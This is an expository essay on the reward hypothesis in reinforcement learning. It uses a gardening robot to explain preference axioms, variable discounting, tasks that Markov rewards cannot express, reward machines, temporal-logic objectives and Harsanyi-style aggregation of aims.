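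The drawback of this formula is that the reward depends on the history h. Suppose the gardener wants the robot to clear the north side before the south side. She values a single pass over the north side at 3, a single pass over the south side at 2, north followed by south at 10, and south followed by north at 6. The robot then receives 3 and then 7 if it starts in the north, or 2 and then 4 if it starts in the south. The pass over the south side earns 7 when it comes second and 2 when it comes first, so whoever gives the reward has to remember what the robot has already done.

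Remembering one earlier pass is easy, but in general the reward may depend on every detail of the history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward. They regard the version of the hypothesis that allows such rewards as trivially true.

### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues start from the fact that preferences over lotteries contain more than an order. They also determine how large one difference is compared with another. Suppose the gardener prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D. In terms of utility,

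u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Moving terms across gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides turns each into the utility of an even gamble, so the same fact can be written without utilities:

½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C

If the first difference is α times the second, the same steps lead to a gamble with unequal chances:

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ~ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C

Now let t·A be the lottery in which the step t happens first and A follows. The new axiom requires the difference between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on t alone. Substituting these differences into the last formula gives

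1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

for every step t and all lotteries A and B. Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference.

Suppose t is an idle minute, worth nothing in itself, that halves the value of whatever follows, so γ(t) is ½. Let A be an afternoon worth 10 and B one worth 4. The axiom compares two gambles. In the first, the gardener has a two-thirds chance of waiting a minute for A and a one-third chance of getting B immediately. In the second, A and B are swapped. The first gamble is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 4, and the second is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 10. Both come to about 4.67, so she is indifferent between them. If γ(t) is 1 instead, the chances are even, and she doesn't mind which afternoon starts a minute late.

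The main theorem then states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where u represents the preferences and the empty history has a utility of 0. The proof takes a few lines. Let A be any history h and B the empty history. Multiplying the axiom through by 1 + γ(t) and dropping the zero term leaves u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so r(t) is simply the utility of the step t by itself. In the other direction, the formula makes u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) the same for every h, and rearranging that gives back the axiom. Applying the formula to one step after another produces r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on, which is the return with a variable discount.

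The gardener's preference for having the north side cleared first violates the fifth axiom. Let t be a pass over the north side, A a pass over the south side, and B a second pass over the north side. By itself, A is worth 1 less than B. After t, A is worth 7 more than B, if a second pass over the bare north side adds nothing to the 3 she already has, so the discount γ(t) would have to be −7. The problem disappears if the robot's observations show which side is already bare.

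The preferences determine γ, and they determine r except for its scale. This is consistent with potential-based shaping, because the theorem concerns a ranking of all finite histories, including unfinished ones. Shaping preserves only the order of policies from the same starting point, and it changes how an unfinished history compares with an empty one.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering the reward and the discount from a person's preferences. It finds break-even probabilities for each possible step and for the same step taken twice. If dropping in a leaf is worth 1 and doing so twice in a row is worth 1.95, then the discount γ for that step is 0.95. They call the algorithm efficient because the work grows only a little faster than the number of possible pairs of observation and action. It is efficient for a robot with a few simple sensors, but a black-and-white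 camera with only 100 pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images. The gardener can't answer questions about each of them, so the proof that her reward exists doesn't give her a practical way to write it down.

### Why one discount factor is too few

The variable discount had a second use besides covering several kinds of task at once. Pitis (2019) had shown in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed discount can't represent some preferences that seem perfectly reasonable. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down from a higher path to the next one, but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that combine the paths. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the utilities of those routes and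 the low path make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high one. Every other fixed discount below 1 also gets the order wrong.

A fixed discount ties together two separate judgments about a path, namely how much the agent loses by taking one more step on it before jumping and how much it is worth to stay on it forever. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth ten times the reward for one step, so the first judgment determines the second. A discount that depends on the state and action provides a second number for each path, so the two judgments can be set independently.

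Pitis derives this kind of discount from seven axioms, four of which are close to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The other three require the agent to ignore differences between policies that it will never act on, to rank plans the same way before and after taking a step, and to care less and less about the distant future. Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount, some reward makes the same policy best and gives it the right value, but that reward may rank inferior policies in the wrong order. This matters if an agent never finds the best policy, which Pitis thinks may be true of every intelligent agent with sufficiently complex goals.

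How much a fixed discount can express therefore depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is just one policy that picks a definite action in each state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the reward hypothesis is easily true, because the designer can give the agent 1 for taking the policy's action and −1 for any other. But then she has to know the right action in every state. Preferences give more information about the alternatives, and she can state them without having solved the task.

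Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced Pitis's extra axioms with one, memorylessness, which requires that the past never reverses a preference about the future. L is at least as good as M after any earlier events if and only if it is at least as good without them. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. They emphasised this result as surprising, since one might expect a Markov-like condition to produce an ordinary sum.

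An ordinary sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the parts of a run can be optimised separately. Suppose that in the morning the robot can sweep the path, which earns a reward of 1 and multiplies the afternoon's reward by 0.1, or do nothing, which earns 0 and leaves the afternoon's reward unchanged. The gardener might have these preferences if the noise of sweeping drives her out of the house, so that she hardly sees the lawn afterwards. In the afternoon the robot gathers leaves, for a reward of 10 or 9. Sweeping by itself is better than doing nothing, and 10 is better than 9 after either morning, so her preferences are memoryless. But they violate additivity, because choosing the better option each time makes the day worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while choosing the worse option each time makes it worth 9.

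Their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, requires that only the beginning and the end matter. Utility is then the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where the way an athlete performs matters. A gardener who cares only about how the garden looks in the evening also has a goal like this.

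| Condition added to the first four axioms | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | u(h), with a reward that may depend on all of h |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| The same with a constant γ | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) |

Shakerinava and colleagues state the version with a constant γ, as does *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). They also fix a small gap between the second and third rows. A discount of 0, which ends a task, violates memorylessness as first stated, because the gardener then has no preferences about the future, rather than the same ones as before. Their revised axiom makes an exception for final events.

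It is less clear whether to allow a multiplier above 1. Suppose guests ring the bell and every leaf gathered from then on matters twice as much. If the robot can see the guests, the reward per leaf can double. If the bell is its only sign of them, the step on which it hears the bell needs a multiplier of 2, which Pitis and memorylessness allow but temporal γ-indifference doesn't. An older argument in economics for a limit of 1 was that repeating such a step would make utilities grow without end. Pitis replied that some repetitions are impossible, and that it makes no sense for a chess program to evaluate the same opening move played repeatedly. The same reply should cover the gardening robot, but the five axioms apply to every finite sequence of steps, including sequences that could never happen in a garden.

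### When there is no preference to express

Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, *Three Dogmas* questions completeness with the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which seem to have no common currency. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes being incommensurable from being incomparable. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if, in the respect that matters for the comparison, neither is better and they are not equally good or related in any other positive way. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as Chang's case of incomparable virtues, but she uses them to show that values without a common unit may still be comparable. Justice may be better than mercy for securing a legitimate state, even if nobody can say by how many units.

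Only incomparability violates completeness directly, but incommensurability is also hard to reconcile with the utility theorem. Anyone who ranks all lotteries in line with the four axioms has a common unit, whether or not she had one in mind. If the gardener is sure that the dahlia matters more than five leaves but has no common unit for them, her preferences must violate at least one of the axioms. Most likely she has no view about the gambles, such as whether five leaves are worth a 10% risk to the dahlia.

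The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) sets out the standard argument that having no view about which of two options is better differs from being indifferent between them. It uses Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Similarly, suppose the gardener has no view on whether five more leaves are better than the dahlia, and a sixth leaf doesn't settle it. A designer who records the gardener's silence as indifference has to conclude that six leaves are better than the dahlia, which the gardener would deny.

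Some philosophers reply that the case is only vague, meaning that one of the three ordinary relations may hold but it is indeterminate which. Chang answers that the two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation that she illustrates by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. If the gardener's preference is vague, a range of reward functions would be acceptable ways of making it precise, but if the options are on a par, every reward function misrepresents them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

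Utility theory can be developed without the completeness axiom. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without the axiom, which he found hard to accept even as an ideal. One of its theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by adding stronger conditions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. For the gardener, one function might make a dahlia worth three leaves and another eight. Ten leaves are worth more than the dahlia under both functions, but five leaves are worth more only under the first, so five leaves and the dahlia remain unranked.

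This suggests that incompleteness is less of a problem for choosing a policy than for ranking them all. If the robot maximises any one function from the set, it never picks a policy that scores lower than some other policy on every function in the set. But the single reward wrongly gives every other policy a definite place in the ranking. By picking the function, the designer also decides how many leaves a dahlia is worth, which the gardener has never specified.

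### People who break the axioms

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists found that people's choices regularly violate the rational model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how a person behaves when pursuing it. For example, a gardener who gives up raking after ten minutes may still want a clear lawn. This reply handles mistakes and weakness of will well. But their result assumes that people can express all their goals rationally. If a person's considered preferences break an axiom, there is no rational goal behind the behaviour for a reward to capture.

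Bowling and colleagues describe somebody who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. They propose a further axiom to rule this out, sequential consistency, which requires a preference between two continuations to stay the same once the events leading up to them are certain. They find this axiom much harder to reject than independence, which implies it, and in this example they seem right, since the person's later choice defeats their own plan. That doesn't justify independence, though, because somebody can reject it and still accept sequential consistency.

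Pitis quotes a review of evidence on human behaviour which found that discounted utility "has little empirical support". Like Bowling and colleagues, Pitis doesn't take this as a refutation, because limited reasoning leads people to violate rational standards. But when a designer infers the reward from what people do, their behaviour is the only evidence about the goal, so it is hard to separate the goal from their pursuit of it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward inferred this way may be inadequate unless the person's preferences satisfy the axioms.

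### What researchers make of the theorem

*Three Dogmas* lists the reward hypothesis as the third dogma of reinforcement learning, after focusing on environments instead of agents and treating learning as the search for a final solution. It recommends abandoning the first two and taking a more nuanced view of the third, which it says is hardly a dogma. It says that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. This seems the right way to use the theorem. Imposing the axioms loses nothing of interest for a lawn with no flower bed, but when a robot has to weigh a dahlia or a child's safety against leaves, completeness and continuity are substantive claims about what the gardener wants.

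*Three Dogmas* also observes that there are probably other languages for goals besides preferences. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen, including rules in formal logic and small programs that produce rewards. They find average reward per step more expressive than Markov reward, whereas Bowling and colleagues include average reward in their theorem. The two results are compatible because Bowling and colleagues let the discount be 1 and ask only which total is eventually larger, while the usual definition of Markov reward fixes a discount below 1. The same reward function can express different goals depending on how its rewards are combined.

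Abel and Ho suspect that researchers chose their rules for combining rewards partly for convenience, because programs can compute a discounted sum of Markov rewards efficiently by working from the value of one state to the value of the next. This efficiency is a good reason to use such rewards for goals that satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't affect whether a particular goal satisfies them.

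## What if the goal depends on what happened earlier?

The gardener who wanted the north side cleared first needed a state that records which side was cleared first. Without such a record, even a very simple goal about the past may have no suitable Markov reward. Abel and colleagues proved this with a single small example that covers all three of their kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of runs.

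### Two piles and two baskets

Suppose the robot comes to two piles of leaves, one after the other, and can put each pile in a left or a right basket. The gardener wants both piles in the same basket so she has only one to carry, and she doesn't mind which. The state shows which pile the robot is at, but not what the baskets hold.

The robot has four possible policies. LL puts both piles in the left basket and RR puts both in the right. LR and RL split them. A Markov reward can only give one number for each combination of pile and basket. Write r₁(L) for the reward for putting the first pile in the left basket, and so on. The returns are then

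V(LL) = r₁(L) + γr₂(L)

V(RR) = r₁(R) + γr₂(R)

V(LR) = r₁(L) + γr₂(R)

V(RL) = r₁(R) + γr₂(L)

The top two lines contain the same four terms as the bottom two, so

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

If LL and RR both scored higher than LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can put the two good policies above the two bad ones, whatever the discount factor. For example, if the gardener gives a reward of 1 for each pile in the left basket and γ is 0.95, LL returns 1.95, LR returns 1, RL returns 0.95 and RR returns 0. RR comes last, although she likes it as much as LL. Each policy here produces one run, so the proof applies to orderings of both policies and runs.

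In Abel and colleagues' version, the agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They add that changing how the actions move it between states doesn't help either. In a blog post about the paper, their example is going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that. Like the preference for clearing the north side first, these goals violate temporal γ-indifference.

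The gardener could get round the problem by rewarding only the left basket. LL is then the best policy, and following it gives her what she wants. The wrong ranking still matters when the robot can't follow LL. If the left basket is blocked when the robot reaches the first pile, it has to use the right basket. The reward still favours the left basket for the second pile, so the gardener ends up with two baskets to carry.

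Adding one bit of memory to the state solves the problem properly. The bit records which basket the first pile went into, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the second pile goes into the same one. LL and RR then both return γ, while LR and RL return 0.

### States the robot never reaches

Abel and colleagues also describe a much less worrying kind of task that no reward can express. Suppose the robot cannot get onto the shed roof, but the gardener accepts only policies that would sweep the roof if the robot were there. Two policies that differ only in whether the robot would sweep the roof or sit still on it behave identically on the lawn. They therefore have the same return under every reward function, and no reward can make the acceptable one better.

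One reply is that these policies don't differ in any way that matters to a goal. Abel and colleagues note that one of Pitis's axioms excludes such preferences. This seems right. If the gardener cares about the roof because somebody might one day put the robot there, then the roof is reachable, and the description of the environment should give it a small probability. A reward for sweeping the roof would then separate the two policies. The same reply doesn't work for the baskets, because the good and bad policies leave the leaves in different places every time.

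### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

If the gardener knows a small environment completely, she can use a procedure from Abel and colleagues that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there isn't one. She then doesn't have to find a proof like the one above for each new task.

It starts by listing, for each policy, how often the robot is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The entries are in the order first pile left, first pile right, second pile left, second pile right, so the list for LL is (1, 0, γ, 0) and the list for LR is (1, 0, 0, γ). A policy's return is the sum of each entry times its reward, so "LL is better than LR" becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns.

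A linear program finds the largest value of a quantity allowed by a set of linear equations and inequalities. Here the quantity is the margin by which the good policies outperform the bad ones. If the largest margin is above zero, the program returns the rewards that achieve it. For the two baskets, the largest margin is zero, so no suitable reward exists.

The program only needs to compare the good policies with bad ones that differ from a good one in a single state. An agent can get from any policy to the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If a reward ranks all the good policies above the bad ones, such a path from a good policy never passes through a bad one. LL and RR are two changes apart, and both policies between them are bad, which also shows why the task has no reward. With the remembered bit, the robot can first change what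 it would do with the second pile if the first were in the right basket. It never reaches that state while it uses the left basket, so the change doesn't affect its return. It can then switch baskets for the first pile and still have a good policy.

The running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description can be enormous. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies to rank. The procedure must also be free to choose any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues proved that if it may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

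They used the procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each point on their graphs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew larger. It also fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as one would expect from the two baskets. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't confined to specially built examples. The experiments don't measure how often people want such tasks, because people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random.

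The results also depend on what it means for a reward to express a set of acceptable policies. The stricter definition requires all acceptable policies to be equally good, while the looser one only requires each to beat every unacceptable policy. Suppose the gardener wants the left basket used at least once, so that only RR is unacceptable. If LL, LR and RL have equal returns, the equation above forces RR to have the same return, so no reward meets the stricter definition. A reward of 1 for each pile in the left basket meets the looser one, because it puts all three above RR. Abel and colleagues found many tasks that a reward could express only in the looser sense. The two-basket goal can't be expressed in either sense.

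In a separate experiment, they trained an agent on their grid with the goal and fire squares, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. They wanted it to learn either of two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. With a reward from the linear program, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

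### One goal in several gardens

A designer may not know which environment the agent will end up in. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

In their example, a robot starts at random on the sunny or the shady side of a garden and has two buttons. The task is to press A on the sunny side and B on the shady side. In one garden, A keeps the robot where it is and B sends it across, so it ends up staying in the sun. In another garden the buttons do the opposite, so the same policy leaves it in the shade. A reward for being in the sun expresses the task in the first garden, and a reward for being in the shade expresses it in the second, but no single reward based only on which side the robot is on expresses it in both.

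Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice, the designer, must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. That conclusion is stronger than their example supports, because their proof considers only rewards that depend on the state. A reward of 1 for pressing the right button would work in both gardens. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but they don't give one. The goal in the example is also odd, since a gardener is more likely to want the robot in the sun than a particular button pressed. When a single reward does exist for a finite list of environments, the linear program can find it by combining the inequalities from all of them.

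The main theorem establishes only that some finite environments have a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho overstate it when they summarise it as applying to every finite environment. In an environment with a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### Reward machines

The remembered bit is a very small example of a reward machine, which tracks what has happened so far and uses it to set the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it with a finite set of memory states and two rules. One rule gives the next memory state from the current one and the events the robot's detectors pick up, and the other gives the reward.

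Suppose the gardener wants the robot to fill the basket, then close the lid, and never cross the flower bed. A sensor clicks when the basket becomes full, but the ordinary state doesn't record the click. The reward machine needs four memory states. It starts in "filling", and the others are "full", "done" and "failed". The last two end the afternoon.

| Memory | What the detectors report | New memory | Reward |
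|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | Sensor clicks, robot off the flower bed | Full | 0 |
| Full | Lid closes, robot off the flower bed | Done | 1 |
| Filling or full | Robot on the flower bed | Failed | 0 |
| Filling or full | Anything else | No change | 0 |

If the robot closes the lid at step 5, with the basket half empty, the memory stays at "filling" and the robot gets no reward. It has to open the lid again and carry on. The sensor clicks at step 20, which changes the memory to "full". When the lid closes at step 22, the robot gets a reward of 1 and the afternoon ends. If it had driven onto the flower bed at step 12, the afternoon would have ended there with no reward.

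Closing the lid earns 0 at step 5 and 1 at step 22, so the reward isn't Markov if we look only at the ordinary state. It becomes Markov once we add the memory state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes this as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning methods work. It also extends reward machines to rewards with random noise, since an ordinary reward machine always gives the same number for the same transition.

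Reward machines can also vary the reward within a stage of the task. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition, each memory state has a reward function, which could, for example, penalize the robot for the energy it uses while filling the basket.

The machine above doesn't quite ensure that the robot never goes onto the flower bed. Suppose the safe route finishes at step 22, while a shortcut finishes at step 20 but has a 5% chance of taking the robot onto the flower bed. With γ = 0.95 and discounting from the first step, the safe route returns 0.95²², or about 0.32. The shortcut returns 0.95 × 0.95²⁰ on average, or about 0.34, so the robot takes it. Without discounting, only the probability of success matters, so the robot takes the safe route.

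This reward, like the ones based on counting leaves, needs reliable sensors, which the gardener has to supply. *RM-VLM* (2026) aims to automate more of the work by turning a task description in ordinary language into a reward machine tied to visual input.

### What memory costs

Adding memory multiplies the number of states. If the robot distinguishes 1,000 situations in the garden, the two working memory states make 2,000 combinations. Remembering ten separate yes-or-no facts about the past would require 1,024 memory states, making more than a million combinations. A simple learner treats each combination separately, so it may have to relearn how to close the lid for each one.

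Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this problem by using each experience several times. After every real step, their program works out what the reward and the next memory state would have been if it had started in each of the other memory states, and it learns from those imagined experiences too. The robot that closed the lid too early therefore learns how to close it, as well as that closing it doesn't fill the basket. The program learned faster than an ordinary learner on grid tasks that included coffee deliveries and on crafting tasks like those in the game *Minecraft*.

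The difference was largest when a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. The learner that reused experience completed nine laps on average by the end of training. An ordinary learner was still no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. Another method, which learned each stage of the task separately, completed about six laps. It taught the robot to reach each point at full speed, so the robot overshot and lost time turning round. Reusing experience takes more computation, because the program has to make one update for each memory state after every step.

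Memory helps only if the agent can see it. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, trained agents to visit letters on a grid in a set order. An agent that could see the memory state learned the task, but one rewarded from a memory it couldn't see didn't learn it reliably, because to that agent the same move in the same place sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Similarly, the gardener could remember the click herself and send the robot the right reward, but the robot still wouldn't know when to close the lid.

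A finite reward machine also can't count without limit. Suppose the robot moves flowerpots off the lawn to get at the leaves and has to put back as many as it moved. With at most five pots, six memory states are enough to record how many are still off the lawn. We can build a machine for any fixed maximum, but no single machine works for every number of pots. A real garden has a limited number of pots, so the practical difficulty is the size of the machine and the work of writing it.

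Donnelly and colleagues deal with this by letting the memory store and compare numbers. In one of their tasks, the agent read a number N from the grid and later had to visit a letter N times. Their agent learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. They also tested counting reward automata, an earlier extension that adds counters to reward machines. The versions they tested were defined only for numbers up to 3 and failed on larger ones. However, a memory that can store any number has infinitely many possible states, so the usual guarantee that a simple learner will find the best policy no longer applies.

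*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, which is a list in which the machine can read and remove only the latest entry. This suits a robot that must find something in a maze and retrace its path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in, and removes it when the robot makes the opposite move on the way out. With four directions and paths of up to 20 moves, the stack could hold any of about 1.5 trillion sequences. But the robot needs only the latest entry to choose its next move, so it has just five cases to distinguish, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can ignore the rest of the stack when doing so changes neither the value of any situation nor the best actions in it. The number of cases an agent must distinguish therefore depends on how much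 of the memory it needs for its decisions, which may be far less than the reward depends on.

### Stating the goal in logic

The gardener could also write her instruction as a logical formula and leave the construction of the reward to a program. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to check that systems behave correctly, adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". Her task becomes

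F(full and F closed) and G(not in the flower bed)

which requires the basket to be full at some point, the lid to be closed then or later, and the robot to stay off the flower bed throughout. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that the formula is true. Varricchione and colleagues note that programs can translate some variants of temporal logic into reward machines, so people can write the goal in one language and train the agent with the other.

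Some formulas are difficult to learn because they concern an endless future. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an agent can learn to satisfy a formula with a guarantee in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the formula is true. The guarantee is that, after a reasonable amount of practice, the agent is highly likely to have a nearly optimal policy.

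Their proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the goal is to reach the compost heap eventually, and the robot has two buttons. In one garden, each press of the left button has probability p of opening the way to the heap, and each press of the right button has the same probability of dropping the robot into a ditch it can never leave. In the other garden, the buttons are swapped. A press that does nothing gives the robot no information about which garden it is in.

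After N practice presses, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p) to the power N. In that case the robot has to guess, and in at least one of the gardens it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep its risk of error below 10%, it needs at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses can guarantee that the risk is that low. Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms, and the amount of practice they needed kept growing as p fell.

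Discounted rewards avoid this problem by making the distant future nearly worthless. If reaching the heap gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.95 and p is 0.001, even the right button is worth only about 0.02, so the robot can guess wrong and still be nearly optimal. Under the formula, the same mistake reduces its probability of success from 1 to 0. The guarantee for discounted rewards therefore holds partly because discounting gives the goal less weight.

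For most garden jobs, the easiest solution is to set a deadline. For example, the formula "Fill the basket and close the lid within 100 steps, without crossing the flower bed before then" can always be judged true or false within 100 steps. The gardener loses very little, because she has no use for a basket filled next year. Yang and colleagues list other solutions, such as telling the agent the smallest probability that any transition can have. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that existing algorithms for temporal logic have worked well in practice, perhaps because real environments have structure that makes learning possible.

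The same paper shows that translating temporal logic into a reward machine with discounted rewards can change the best policy, as the shortcut past the flower bed illustrates. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation that preserves the best policy by using the average reward per step over an endless run. This translation still needs a reward machine. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must visit a petrol station exactly once. A machine can track whether the agent has made no visits, one visit or more, and give a reward of 1 at every step while the count is one. Without memory, the reward at a given spot on the road would be the same however many visits the agent had made. The translation doesn't remove the difficulty of learning the best policy from a limited amount of practice.

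### No language covers all the others

Temporal logic and reward machines can both express the same-basket task, but they differ in which other goals they can express. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying goals. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first could express every ordering of policies that the second could. They found that reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express an ordering that the other two can't.

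In temporal logic, "never" can be an absolute requirement. Suppose a robot that runs forever has the same small probability of entering the flower bed at every step. Its probability of never entering is 0, however small the risk per step, while a robot with no risk has a probability of 1. Discounted rewards, including those from a reward machine, can't produce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy can change the return only slightly. But under the temporal logic formula, a risk of one in a million per step is also no better than a risk of one in ten, though most gardeners would prefer the smaller risk.

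A formula is also either true or false of a given run. If nothing is random, temporal logic can sort policies into at most two groups, so it can't rank finishing in one hour above finishing in two, and two above three. Discounted rewards can do this easily. Average reward can give any number of grades, but it isn't affected by what happens in a limited period at the start. A robot that clears the lawn today and keeps it clear forever scores the same as one that does so starting next month.

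Subramani and colleagues showed that average reward and Markov reward can each express orderings that the other can't, so Abel and Ho's ranking of average reward above Markov reward is misleading. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages is more useful for comparing how easily a program can compute with each one. Average reward and temporal logic allow the same efficient calculation of values as Markov reward. Abel and Ho write that reward-producing programs can express goals that involve time and composition, but they describe what these programs offer for computation only as "diverse".

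Subramani and colleagues didn't measure how hard it is to find good policies in each language, but they suspect that the most expressive languages are intractable in general. At the extreme, listing every policy in order can express any ranking but is impractical. Their comparison also has limits that matter for reward machines. It uses a constant discount factor, and it ranks only policies that depend on the current state alone, so the robot can't use the machine's memory when choosing what to do. They say that many of their results, but not all, carry over to policies that can use the history.

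They advise designers to learn several of these languages and choose one to suit the task. Designers often make this choice without noticing, for instance when a program learns the reward from people's judgments. According to Subramani and colleagues, many such programs produce a number for each single step, including one that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Using such a program means assuming that the goal has a Markov reward. If the gardener showed it afternoons with one full basket and afternoons with two half-full ones, and its state left out what the baskets held, it could not learn the difference however much feedback she gave.

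## Can several aims be added up into one number?

So far the gardener has combined her aims by adding. The robot earned 1 for each leaf, lost 5 for each broken flowerpot, and maximised the total. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, adding is the only way to combine several sets of preferences. When those conditions fail, maximising a weighted sum may never produce the result she wants, although maximising a single reward of another kind sometimes will.

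### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi asked how the preferences of a society's members bear on what is best for all of them. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to any agent with several aims, whether these come from several people or from one person with competing interests.

Suppose the gardener wants the robot to gather leaves and water flowers. Her ranking of lotteries by leaves alone must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so must her ranking by flowers alone and her overall ranking. The remaining condition links the three. If two lotteries are equally good for leaves and equally good for flowers, they must be equally good overall. Economists call this Pareto indifference. It follows that her overall utility is

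V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the utilities for leaves and flowers, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work in the garden. Put each aim on a scale from 0 to 1, and write (l, f) for a day with a leaf utility of l and a flower utility of f. Now compare two coin tosses. The first gives (l, f) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (l, 0) on heads and (0, f) on tails. Both offer a 50% chance of l for the leaves and a 50% chance of f for the flowers, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good overall:

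½V(l, f) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(l, 0) + ½V(0, f)

If V(0, 0) is 0, this leaves V(l, f) = V(l, 0) + V(0, f), so the overall utility is the sum of a part for leaves and a part for flowers. Each part is proportional to that aim's own utility. Under either aim's utility, the day (l, 0) is as good as a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability l and (0, 0) otherwise, so V(l, 0) is l times V(1, 0). The weight on leaves is therefore V(1, 0), the overall utility of a day that is perfect for the leaves and worthless for the flowers.

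This weight is that day's break-even probability between a perfect day and a worthless one. If that probability is 40%, leaves have a weight of 0.4 and flowers have a weight of 0.6.

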